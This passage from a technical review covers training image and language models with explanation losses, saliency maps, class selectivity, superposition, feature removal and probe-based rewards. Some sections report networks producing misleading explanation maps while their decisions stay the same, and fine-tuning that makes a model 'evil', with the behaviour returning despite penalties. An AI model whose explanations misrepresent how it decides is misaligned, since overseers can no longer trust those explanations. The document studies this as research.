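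They argue that all of these penalties make the network rely less on how often each answer occurred in training. The results on yes/no questions support this. "No" is more common than "yes" in the training set but less common in the test set, so the baseline answered "no" too often and scored below 50%. Anything that makes it answer "no" less often raises the score. Accuracy on counting questions, which require the network to find objects, rose only from 12.0% to 13.8% with HINT and human cues. Accuracy on the training set fell by 6 to 14 points. It also fell on the ordinary VQAv2 dataset, where the answer frequencies from training are useful. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a slight gain on VQAv2, but they continued training on the whole training set rather than only on the questions with cues.

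Human cues did improve the explanations. They raised the rank correlation between the network's importance scores and the human ones from 0.01 to 0.10, while fixed random cues raised it to 0.05. This brought no extra accuracy, and the explanations remained poor. In 70% of HINT's correct answers, the region that mattered most to the network was not among the three most relevant ones.

### X-rays from different hospitals

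VQA-CP rewards forgetting, so it may be an unusual test. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, studied shortcuts in pictures instead and measured accuracy and explanation quality side by side. They compared ordinary training with five methods that use a mask of the relevant region:

- **Right for the right reasons** is the masked gradient penalty described above.
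- **GradMask** also penalises gradients outside the region, but uses the gradient of the difference between the two logits.
- **ActDiff** penalises the distance between the network's internal features for the full picture and for a copy whose background pixels have been shuffled.
- **Adversarial** trains a second network to tell the features of full and shuffled pictures apart, and trains the classifier to prevent this.
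- **Masked** simply trains on the shuffled copies.

In the first experiment, a synthetic task, the network had to tell whether a picture contained one cross or two. The training pictures also had a small box, in the bottom left corner when there was one cross and in the bottom right when there were two. In the test pictures the corners were swapped. A network trained the ordinary way relied on the box and got an AUROC of zero, so it ranked every test picture the wrong way round. All five methods avoided this, although the two gradient penalties trained unstably and never reached the best performance. On this task, networks with better saliency maps were also more accurate, except that the Masked networks generalised well while their maps still highlighted the box.

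The X-ray tasks used real shortcuts. For the site shift, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients came from one of two hospital datasets in training and from the other in testing. For the view shift, it had to detect pneumonia, and the same imbalance applied to the direction of the X-ray through the patient, either front to back or back to front. The mask for the site task was a circle that excluded the edges of the picture, and the masks for the view task were boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

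| Training | Site shift: AUROC | Site shift: map overlap | View shift: AUROC | View shift: map overlap | No site shift: AUROC | No view shift: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 93 | 76 |
| Masked | 77 | 38 | 56 | 7 | 90 | 50 |
| ActDiff | 73 | 62 | 68 | 8 | 63 | 60 |
| Adversarial | 68 | 36 | 62 | 10 | 92 | 65 |
| GradMask | 74 | 57 | 49 | 17 | 94 | 75 |
| Right for the right reasons | 57 | 38 | 21 | 11 | 93 | 75 |

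All figures are percentages averaged over ten runs. AUROC here measures how well the network separates sick from healthy patients. Map overlap is the area shared by the mask and the most salient pixels, divided by the total area they cover together.

Several methods improved performance under distribution shift, but closer overlap between a method's maps and the annotations did not reliably predict improvement. Under the view shift, ActDiff raised AUROC from 20% to 68%, although its map overlap fell slightly. GradMask had the best maps but performed no better than guessing. Under the site shift, the Masked networks had the highest AUROC, though it varied a lot between runs, and their maps were slightly worse than those from ordinary training. The original right-for-the-right-reasons penalty did not help with either shift. Without a shift, most of the methods had no effect or made performance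 worse.

One likely reason is that a shortcut in X-rays need not be confined to one region. A different machine or viewing angle probably changes brightness and texture across the whole image, including inside the mask. Viviano and colleagues add that a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a filter learned from inside the mask can still respond to something outside it. They caution that they used small datasets and large shifts. They also did not train with random masks, so we cannot tell from their study whether the gains depended on marking the right region.

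### Studies where human cues helped

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, answered the random-cue experiment directly. Their method trains a question-answering network to do four things:

- give the right answer when it sees only the important regions;
- give every answer equal probability when it sees only the unimportant ones;
- have small gradients for unimportant regions;
- have gradients that match the human importance scores.

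They tested it on three datasets with changed answer frequencies, and repeated the training with random cues:

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random regions hidden | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT's ranking loss | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| VisFIS, human cues | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random cues | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

The gain from VisFIS disappeared with random cues, so it depends on the human information. But the gap between the last two rows probably overstates the value of that information. With random cues, VisFIS often hides the object the question is about and then trains the network to answer anyway, which is likely to do harm. The network trained with random regions hidden is a fairer baseline, and VisFIS beat it by 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact masks. The gain was smaller for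 LXMERT, a stronger network, whose accuracy on CLEVR-XAI rose from 73.8% to 74.8%.

Two of the four objectives change the training inputs and do not involve an explanation, so Ying and colleagues also tested each objective alone on CLEVR-XAI. Matching gradients to human scores raised accuracy by 4.8 points, and training the model to answer from only the important regions raised it by 4.1. Using all four objectives together raised it by 7.0. An explanation loss can therefore help by itself when the masks are exact, but much of its benefit overlaps with the benefit of hiding irrelevant regions.

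Poor cues may explain some of the earlier failures. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the object detector had correctly recognised everything relevant in only 30% of their GQA training questions. The usual method also selects cues only by position, and more than half of the regions it marked as relevant were irrelevant. A network trained to rely on such regions may learn nothing useful. They therefore added the missing objects to the training data, chose cues by content as well as position, and tested on questions where the detector had found everything relevant.

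Under the usual conditions, HINT and SCR slightly lowered accuracy after the change in answer frequencies, while VisFIS raised it from 43.2% to 44.1%. Under the corrected conditions, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.2% with HINT, 64.3% with SCR and 68.8% with VisFIS. Supervising attention weights, which had failed before, raised it to 66.2%. The results on VQA-HAT were inconsistent.

The main comparison included less accurate cues, which Reich and Schultz chose by position alone, but no random ones. Training on the corrected data with these less accurate cues lowered accuracy by 2.4 points for VisFIS and by less than a point for HINT and SCR. Cue quality therefore matters for VisFIS, but much of the small gain from HINT and SCR could still come from regularisation.

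CYBORG has been tested with several replacement maps, on tasks where the test data contain new kinds of fake. The face detector had to recognise synthetic faces from generators that were absent from training, and the iris detector had to recognise attempts to deceive an iris scanner, such as printed eyes and patterned contact lenses. Boyd and colleagues report these AUROC figures:

| Map used in training | Faces, DenseNet | Faces, Inception | Irises, DenseNet | X-rays, DenseNet |
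|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 55.5 | 88.1 | 73.4 |
| Random noise | 55.9 | 67.5 | 88.9 | 69.9 |
| Inverted human map | 46.0 | 66.2 | 82.3 | 44.4 |
| Blob in the centre | 75.4 | 73.8 | 84.8 | 72.6 |
| Human map | 71.4 | 70.4 | 92.9 | 76.2 |

Only human maps gave a clear improvement for irises and X-rays, which is good evidence that the location of the marks matters. To match that improvement without human maps, the researchers needed about 2.5 times as much training data for irises and five to six times as much for X-rays.

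The evidence from faces is weaker. With the Inception network, random noise produced 80% of the gain from human maps, and inverted maps produced most of it. A blob in the centre of every picture worked better than the human maps on both networks. Boyd and colleagues say this is because the pictures were prepared with every face centred, so the blob covers roughly the features that people mark. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that people didn't need to mark each face individually.

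### Maps that mislead

Training on explanations can also make them less trustworthy. A network can satisfy the loss by changing its map while making its decisions as before. For class activation maps, this takes only a small change to the final layer. Suppose that the same vector $v$ is added to the weights of every class. The maps become

$$M_c(u,v') + \sum_n v_n f_n(u,v')$$

where $(u,v')$ is a position in the picture. Every logit rises by the same amount, so all of the maps change but the predictions do not. The alignment losses have the same loophole.

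In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) produced such misleading maps by training networks with a CYBORG-style loss and false human maps that marked only the edges of each picture. Most of the resulting class activation maps highlighted the edges. Earlier research had found that maps can be manipulated this way without harming accuracy. If a loss can move a map away from the evidence without changing the decisions, it can presumably also move a map onto the region that a doctor would mark.

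To remedy this, they subtract the map of the wrong class from the map of the right one. The shared part cancels, and in their examples the difference highlighted the chest or the face again. Training this difference to match human maps raised AUROC on synthetic faces from 60.2% to 65.1%, but lowered it from 78.6% to 77.0% on irises and from 86.6% to 85.7% on X-rays. A version that pushes the two classes' maps apart beat the usual loss by 0.7 points on faces and 0.4 points on irises, far less than the variation between runs. The comparison did not include random maps.

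Ying and colleagues tested whether the link between correct answers and explanations that match human ones depends on how faithful the explanations are. They called an explanation faithful if hiding the regions it marks as important lowers the network's confidence and keeping only those regions preserves it. Across 4 million predictions, the network was correct about 90% of the time when a faithful explanation closely matched the human one, and about 12.5% of the time when a faithful explanation matched it poorly. For unfaithful explanations, the match was almost unrelated to whether the answer was correct. These results are correlational, but they fit the premise that a network does better when it uses the right region. They also mean that a convincing explanation isn't evidence that the network used the right region until someone has checked that the explanation is faithful.

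A network can pass the benchmarks without using the relevant region, which makes the problem harder to notice. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, found that on GQA questions with changed answer frequencies, about two thirds of the correct answers from two different networks did not rely properly on the relevant objects. Accuracy on such a test can therefore rise without the network using the picture better, or fail to rise when it does.

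A network can satisfy a penalty on irrelevant pixels by being insensitive to them at each training picture but sensitive to them nearby. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) makes this harder by penalising the importance of those pixels throughout a small region around each picture. The paper reports an average accuracy gain of 6 points over earlier methods on its real-world benchmarks, and says that masks for 20% of the training examples were enough. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) added misleading features to the training data and found that networks trained with explanations did best on clean test data. Both results are for shortcuts that the annotations exclude, as in Decoy MNIST.

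Researchers still choose the strength of the penalty by trial and error. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) found a trade-off between the quality of the explanations and the weight of the explanation loss on medical images with imprecise annotations. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) repeats the older concern that such training may improve how explanations look without improving how the network decides.

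### Calibration and attacks

Most of these studies measured accuracy or AUROC after a shift in the data. They did not measure calibration or adversarial robustness, so they give little direct evidence about either.

Ying and colleagues came closest to studying uncertainty. They measured the probability a network gives its chosen answer when it sees only irrelevant regions, where it should be unsure. This averaged 55% after ordinary training and 44% after VisFIS. The improvement came from the uncertainty objective, which lowered the figure to 4% when used alone. Training only to match gradients to human scores raised it to 64%, and training only to answer from the important regions raised it to 81%. Both raised accuracy, so a network can get better at using the right evidence and still become more confident when that evidence is missing.

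The right-for-the-right-reasons loss can also affect confidence in a way that has nothing to do with reasons. With two classes, the gradient it penalises is

$$\nabla(\log p_1 + \log p_2) = (1 - 2p_1)\,\nabla(z_1 - z_2)$$

The first factor is zero when the network gives both classes 50%. Lowering the confidence in a prediction from 99% to 60% would cut the penalty by 96%, even if the gap between the logits depended on the forbidden pixels as much as before. The cross-entropy loss counteracts this, but a strong penalty could still make a network underconfident. Reducing the penalty this way might also have contributed to the method's poor results on X-rays. GradMask removes the factor by using the logits directly. CYBORG rescales its maps, so its explanation loss, like the cosine alignment loss, can affect calibration only indirectly.

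A masked penalty protects only part of the image against attacks. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, an attack with a limit of 8/255 raised the loss by about 0.96. If the object fills a quarter of the image and training removes the gradient everywhere else, an attacker can still raise the loss by about 0.24 by changing the object alone. The rise will be larger if the network compensates for the lost background by relying more on the object, which this kind of training encourages.

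## Regularising and editing internal features of image models

Some researchers shape a network's internal features during training or remove unwanted ones afterwards, rather than using saliency maps and annotations to constrain how it uses its input. These changes can make the network more robust, but a change that helps against adversarial attacks may worsen performance on corrupted images. Attacks may succeed because networks store more features than they have units, but the evidence for this theory comes mostly from toy models.

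### Selective units and superposition

In a convolutional network, a unit is one channel of a layer, with its activity averaged over the picture. Its class selectivity compares its average activity on its favourite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average on all other classes, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

The index is 0 if a unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one. A unit with an average activation of 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.5.

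A monosemantic unit responds to one kind of thing, and a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Monosemanticity differs slightly from class selectivity. For example, a unit that responds only to fur is monosemantic but has low class selectivity, because many animals have fur.

Polysemantic units may result from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. A layer with $m$ units can have at most $m$ perpendicular directions, so the directions of some features must overlap. Reading one of these features also picks up part of the features it overlaps with, which is called interference.

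Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with three features in two units. The three directions are 120° apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which makes all three readouts correct. If the first two features are both active with a value of 1, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at half its strength. If all three are equally active, they cancel out and the readouts are all 0, as if no feature were active. Superposition therefore works well only when features are rarely active together.

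A layer can have polysemantic units without using superposition. For example, if two perpendicular features lie at 45° to the axes of two units, both units respond to both features, but the features don't interfere.

### Raising and lowering class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, trained networks to minimise

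$$L - \alpha\,\mu_{\text{SI}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{SI}}$ is the average selectivity of the network's units, leaving out the final layer. A positive $\alpha$ makes units more selective and a negative $\alpha$ makes them less so.

Lowering selectivity improved robustness to image corruption. A ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet averaged 13.5% accuracy on corrupted images without the regulariser and 17% with $\alpha = -2$. Accuracy rose on all 15 types of corruption. Results were similar for a ResNet-50, and for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose on 14 of 19 types. Strongly raising selectivity reduced accuracy on corrupted images.

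Part of the gain could come from better overall accuracy, since lower selectivity can also help on clean pictures. To account for this, Leavitt and Morcos divided accuracy on corrupted pictures by accuracy on clean ones in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), an earlier version of the study. At the highest severity, this ratio still improved for 12 of the 15 corruption types on Tiny ImageNet.

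Adversarial robustness changed in the opposite direction. Networks with higher selectivity kept more of their accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks. Their lower clean accuracy hid this advantage at very small perturbations, but the advantage became clear at larger ones.

As expected, training with AugMix, which improves corruption robustness, made units less selective, while adversarial training with PGD made them more selective, especially when the training attacks were strong.

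Spreading information over many units might help against corruption but not against attacks. Suppose four units carry the same evidence and the network averages them. If independent noise shifts each unit by about 1, the average typically shifts by 0.5. An attacker who shifts all four units by 1 in the same direction shifts the average by 1. Leavitt and Morcos also found that units in low-selectivity networks responded more consistently to small input changes, which they think makes these networks easier to attack.

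The result on attacks is less certain than the result on corruption. The PGD attack used steps of 0.0001 and a limit of 16/255, so it would need more than 600 steps to reach the limit if both numbers are on the same scale. Both attacks also follow gradients. Leavitt and Morcos checked for gradient masking and concluded that it doesn't fully explain the result, so it may still explain part of it.

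It is also unclear whether selectivity itself provides the protection. The network's outputs were less sensitive to small input changes when selectivity was higher, so the regulariser may work partly as an indirect gradient penalty. Researchers could test this by penalising sensitivity directly until it reaches the same level, then comparing robustness. They could also train with selectivity computed for random groups of pictures instead of real classes. If this gave the same protection, the protection would not depend on the semantic content of the units.

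### Monosemantic features and wrong labels

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, studied robustness to wrong training labels. They trained a ResNet-18 without labels, using contrastive learning, which teaches a network to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same picture. They then froze the network, deliberately made some of the training labels wrong, and trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the network's features.

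They compared the ordinary features with two more monosemantic versions. One came from a sparse autoencoder trained on the frozen features. The other came from non-negative contrastive learning, which applies a ReLU to the features during the original training. This makes most of them zero for any given picture, and each remaining feature tends to respond to a single class. The probe's test accuracy was:

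| Wrong labels | CIFAR-100: ordinary | CIFAR-100: sparse autoencoder | CIFAR-100: non-negative | ImageNet-100: ordinary | ImageNet-100: sparse autoencoder | ImageNet-100: non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.5% | 54.4% | 52.8% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 49.9% | 51.3% | 52.3% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 35.7% | 39.1% | 44.9% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Monosemantic features raised accuracy by 3.4 to 13.7 percentage points when 90% of the labels were wrong, but gave no benefit and sometimes a small loss when the labels were correct.

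A probe can learn from labels that are 90% wrong because the errors are spread evenly over the other 99 classes. Of the 500 training pictures in each CIFAR-100 class, about 50 keep the right label, while each wrong label appears only four or five times. The right label is still by far the most common, so a probe does well if it learns the overall pattern and doesn't memorise individual labels.

The monosemantic features may help simply by making memorising harder. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on a few labelled pictures, the non-negative version had lower accuracy on the training pictures but higher accuracy on new ones, which is typical of a regulariser. Both kinds of monosemantic feature are also sparse, so a fair control would be an equally sparse set of features with no clear meaning, such as random combinations of the original features, keeping only the largest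 values and setting the rest to zero.

Robustness to wrong labels also differs greatly from adversarial robustness, because wrong labels affect training, whereas an attacker changes the test pictures. The probe computes a score $w \cdot f(x)$, where $f$ is the frozen network. Label noise can damage only the weights $w$, but an attacker follows the gradient of the whole score with respect to $x$, which passes through $f$. At best, resistance to label noise gives the probe that correct labels would have produced, and that probe is probably easy to attack if $f$ was trained without any defence.

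Zhang and colleagues also trained probes with correct labels and tested them on noisy images. The probes that used monosemantic features did better, especially when the noise was strong. This seems to conflict with Leavitt and Morcos, who found that selective units reduce corruption robustness. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues changed only the features at the end of the network, while Leavitt and Morcos also changed the selectivity of earlier layers. An early layer that must separate the classes may lose general information about edges and textures that later layers need.

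### Does superposition make networks vulnerable?

Superposition could explain adversarial examples. Natural inputs activate few features at once, so interference between features is usually small. But an attacker can make small changes to many features at once, chosen so that their interference adds up in one readout.

The size of this effect follows from the overlaps. Suppose that $d$ features have directions $w_1, \dots, w_d$ of length 1 in a layer with $m$ units, and that an attacker can change the feature values by a total L2 length of $\epsilon$. Before any ReLU, the largest possible change in the readout of feature $i$ is

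$$\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

If the directions are perpendicular, this equals $\epsilon$. If there are more features than units, the sum under the root is at least $d/m$ on average, by a standard bound that Shi and colleagues derive. For a layer that stores 100 features in 20 units, that average is at least 5, so a typical attack can do about 2.2 times as much damage as in the perpendicular case, or five times as much in squared error.

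*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) tested whether superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, makes the network more vulnerable to adversarial attack. The network was trained to compress a list of features into fewer units and then reconstruct it. Its vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per unit.

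Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated this with 100 features and 20 units. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often features were active. Under the original type of attack, superposition and vulnerability had a correlation of about 0.99. The relation was less regular under a gradient attack, with vulnerability dropping at the point where features formed pairs in opposite directions.

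Changing how often features are active also changes the test inputs, so these networks differ in more than superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should bias the results against their hypothesis, since fewer active features give an attacker fewer active ReLUs to exploit. They also adversarially trained the toy networks, which reduced superposition even when the features were active equally often.

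Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied toy classifiers instead. Each input contains separate evidence for every class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must pass this evidence through a narrow layer before choosing a class. The L2 attack that most increases the lead of class $b$ over class $a$ is then proportional to

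$$W_e^\top (w_b - w_a)$$

where $W_e$ maps the input to the narrow layer and each $w$ is the direction from which the network reads one class. PGD found attacks close to this prediction, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. Attacks also transferred between networks with similar arrangements of class directions. The success rate was 5% when the training data left the arrangement free and 98% when correlations in the data fixed it.

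When the researchers widened the layer so that each class had its own direction, perpendicular to the others, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if the correct answer, recalculated from the changed input, stayed the same. A network with enough room can learn the exact rule for calculating that answer, which makes such an attack impossible. Photographs have no simple rule that a wide layer could learn perfectly, so the result may not extend to image models.

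### Evidence from image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also put a narrow layer before the final layer of vision transformers. They used the overlap between class directions to predict how each attack would change the scores of uninvolved classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. Interference from this overlap therefore helps determine what an attack looks like when the layer is narrow.

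But this doesn't show that less interference makes the network harder to attack. Shi and colleagues point out that adversarial robustness in these transformers stayed low and roughly constant as the layer's width changed. Superposition in earlier layers may have kept the networks vulnerable, or something else may have. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

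Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they compared ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet at different strengths. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately at the same sparsity. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. However, earlier studies cited by Leavitt and Morcos found that adversarial training makes a network's activity vary along fewer dimensions, which should make it easier to reconstruct even if superposition stays the same.

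Gorton and Lewis also found that attacked pictures activate more of the autoencoder's features than clean ones do. In the last of the four stages they tested, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under PGD but only to 128 under FGSM. Interference would produce this kind of increase, but an autoencoder trained on clean pictures might also need more features to reconstruct unfamiliar activity.

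Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained results that don't fit the simple theory. They estimated the number of features in a layer from each autoencoder feature's share $p_i$ of the total activity:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

Four features with equal shares of the activity count as 4, but if one has 70% and the others have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. Dividing $F$ by the number of units gives a measure of superposition.

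If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce the measured number of features. It did so for small networks and hard tasks, by up to 60% on ten-class problems, but on two-class problems the number sometimes doubled. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training halved the number in some early layers and raised it up to fourfold in later ones. Networks with spare capacity may therefore become robust by adding features.

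These counts depend on the quality and settings of the autoencoder, so the experiment doesn't rule out the theory. But it shows that the evidence from real networks depends on how superposition is measured. Gorton and Lewis used reconstruction error and concluded that adversarial training reduces superposition, while Bereska and colleagues counted effective features and found that it can increase it.

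The evidence on dimensionality is inconsistent too. Stevinson and colleagues found that stronger weight decay compresses a transformer's activity into fewer dimensions and makes attacks follow interference more closely, which they suggest can make networks more vulnerable. But in Leavitt and Morcos's experiments, networks with lower-dimensional activity in their early layers were more robust.

### Feature purification

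Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, offer an explanation that doesn't require more features than dimensions. They assume that each input combines a few of many features, and that the features' directions are perpendicular. They prove that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network can then give almost perfect accuracy on clean inputs but almost zero accuracy under small attacks, even with unlimited training data.

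The weakness arises because gradient descent teaches each neuron a useful feature but also adds a little of almost every other feature to its weights, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture. Suppose that a neuron has a weight of 1 on its main feature and 0.005 on each of 10,000 others. If a clean input has 20 of those others active at 1 or −1, the mixture typically changes the neuron's input by only about 0.02. An attacker who raises all 10,000 by 0.01 changes the neuron's input by 0.5, with a perturbation whose L2 length is only 1. Many neurons can share the same mixture, so one small perturbation can affect them all.

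Adversarial training removes the mixtures and leaves most of each feature intact. In the example, the neuron's weights before and after removal have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Allen-Zhu and Li report a similar pattern in AlexNet and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. Most neurons' weights stayed close to their values after clean training, even though the ResNet-34's robust accuracy rose from 0% to more than 42%. Some similarity is expected because adversarial training started from the clean weights.

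The purification and superposition explanations both attribute a network's vulnerability to many small overlaps that clean inputs rarely expose. If superposition is the cause, a robust network should store fewer features or arrange them with less interference. Under purification, it can keep its features and remove only the mixtures, which fits more easily with the rising feature counts that Bereska and colleagues found. Both explanations could be partly right.

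The experiments also differ in whether the researchers changed the supposed cause or only measured something related to it:

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toy networks, Gorton and Lewis | Superposition, through how often features are active | More superposition, more vulnerability |
| Toy classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues | Width of the narrow layer | No successful attacks once every class has its own direction |
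| Vision transformers, Stevinson and colleagues | Width of the narrow layer | Different attacks, but little change in robustness |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis | Robustness, through adversarial training | Lower autoencoder error |
| Several image classifiers, Bereska and colleagues | Robustness, through adversarial training | Feature counts rise or fall |
| ResNets, Leavitt and Morcos | Class selectivity | Higher selectivity, less vulnerability |

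Only the toy experiments changed superposition and found a corresponding change in robustness. The two adversarial training experiments show that robustness affects internal features, but not that superposition causes vulnerability. Leavitt and Morcos changed the class selectivity of features in real image classifiers, but class selectivity doesn't measure superposition.

### Removing unwanted features

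A developer can also edit a trained network by removing a feature that it shouldn't use. Hernandez and colleagues did this in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), using a system that describes in words what each neuron responds to. They trained a classifier on images in which printed text indicated the class. Removing neurons that the system described as responding to text made the classifier more accurate on images with misleading text.

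Suppose an image classifier is given a picture of a dog with the word "cat" printed beside it. Without its text neuron, the classifier gives dog a logit of 3 and cat a logit of 1.8. The text neuron has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards cat, so it raises the cat logit by 2 to 3.8, and the classifier predicts cat. Setting the neuron's activity to zero returns the cat logit to 1.8, and the classifier correctly predicts dog.

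A similar edit can remove a direction instead of a neuron. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus and colleagues looked for directions in the last internal layer of ImageNet classifiers that respond to something other than the object, such as a bird feeder in pictures of hummingbirds. People identified the harmful directions from example pictures, and the researchers reduced the influence of those directions on the prediction without retraining the network.

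If $h$ is the layer's activity and $v$ is the unwanted direction, with length 1, removing it completely gives

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

The logit of class $c$ falls by $(v \cdot h)(w_c \cdot v)$, where $w_c$ holds that class's weights. The edit therefore affects every class whose weights overlap with $v$, and it also damages other features in superposition. In the example with three features in two units, removing the first feature's direction cuts the readout of the second from 1 to 0.75, even when the first isn't active. Tests of an edit should therefore include ordinary pictures as well as those with the shortcut.

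Researchers can test whether the interpretation matters by removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons with similar average activity. A stricter control would choose neurons only by how much their removal helps on held-out pictures with misleading text. If this control worked equally well, the developer would need the held-out pictures but not the descriptions.

Such controls are worth running. Shi and colleagues cite a study of a language model in which the inputs that most activated random directions looked coherent about as often as those that most activated real neurons. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a distinct role. Leavitt and Morcos note that earlier experiments that removed individual neurons gave mixed results, and that highly selective neurons can be irrelevant or even harmful to accuracy.

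In related work described by Shi and colleagues, Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into several sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. On logical tasks, this made neurons less polysemantic and improved accuracy. It also improved accuracy in image classifiers. But splitting the neurons at random gave nearly the same improvement, so most of the gain didn't require knowing which features each neuron contained.

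A successful edit protects only against attacks that use the feature it removes. An attacker using PGD can change any pixel and exploit any remaining feature, so a classifier that no longer responds to misleading text may be just as vulnerable to adversarial perturbations as before.

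## Training language models with signals from their internal features

The edits to image classifiers mostly removed features from a finished network. With language models, researchers more often use internal features during training, either as a source of reward or as directions to add or remove. Some of these signals clearly matter, because random directions used in their place have almost no effect. But simpler methods, such as mixing in ordinary data, often work almost as well, and there is very little evidence on whether the trained models are better calibrated.

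### Probes and concept directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. For each token, it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, more specialised set of texts.

A probe is a small classifier that reads this activity. If $h$ is the residual stream at some layer, the simplest probe computes

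$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples, such as true and false statements, without changing the model. Here $q$ could be the estimated probability that a statement is false.

A concept direction is a direction in the residual stream that represents one property. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi et al., 2025) finds directions for character traits by having a model answer questions under two sets of instructions, for example to be evil and to be helpful. The persona vector for evil is the average activation during the evil answers minus the average during the helpful ones.

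A probe's score can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the model writes several answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty such as $\lambda(v \cdot h)^2$ in the loss discourages the activations $h$ from having a component along a direction $v$. A constraint changes the activations directly during training, by removing their component along $v$ or adding a multiple of $v$.

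A simplified training step shows how these differ. Suppose the training text is a malicious answer, and let $s$ be the model's activity along a "malice" direction. The model starts at $s = 1$ but would predict the answer best at $s = 3$, so we can take the loss to be $\tfrac12(s-3)^2$.

| What the trainer does | First push on $s$ | Where $s$ settles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | Up by 2 | 3 |
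| Adds a penalty of $\tfrac12 s^2$ | Up by 1 | 1.5 |
| Removes the direction during training | None | 1 |
| Adds 4 along the direction during training | Down by 2 | −1 |

Adding malice seems an odd way to prevent it. But with the extra 4, the activity is 5, which is more than the malicious answer calls for, so training pushes it down. When the trainer removes the extra 4 afterwards, the model is left with less malice than it started with. (Subtracting 4 during training would do the opposite, and $s$ would settle at 7.)

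Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, observed this reversal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Ordinary training on evil answers raised the model's activity along the evil vector by 5.7. Adding the vector during training made the activity fall by 7.0 instead.

The simplified example leaves out the thousands of other directions through which a model can learn the same behaviour. When Grant and colleagues deleted only the part of the gradient that lay along the evil vector, the model still became about as evil as before, scoring 89.6 out of 100 compared with 90.0. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes two earlier studies in which the behaviour returned despite penalties on unwanted features, in one case through other directions.

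### Rewarding true statements

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to reduce false statements by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model. Fact-checking long answers takes a lot of work, because a grader has to find every claim and search the web for evidence. The researchers had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fact-check a set of answers, then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's internal activity.

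During reinforcement learning, each step runs as follows:

1. Gemma writes a long answer to a question about a subject such as biology or law.
2. One probe finds the factual claims and another estimates the probability that each is false.
3. If a claim looks false, the trainer asks Gemma in a separate context to keep, retract or correct it.
4. A further probe estimates how likely it is that the retraction or correction resolved the error. The reward is this estimate multiplied by scores for readability and relevance.
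5. The trainer updates Gemma's weights to make high-reward responses more likely.

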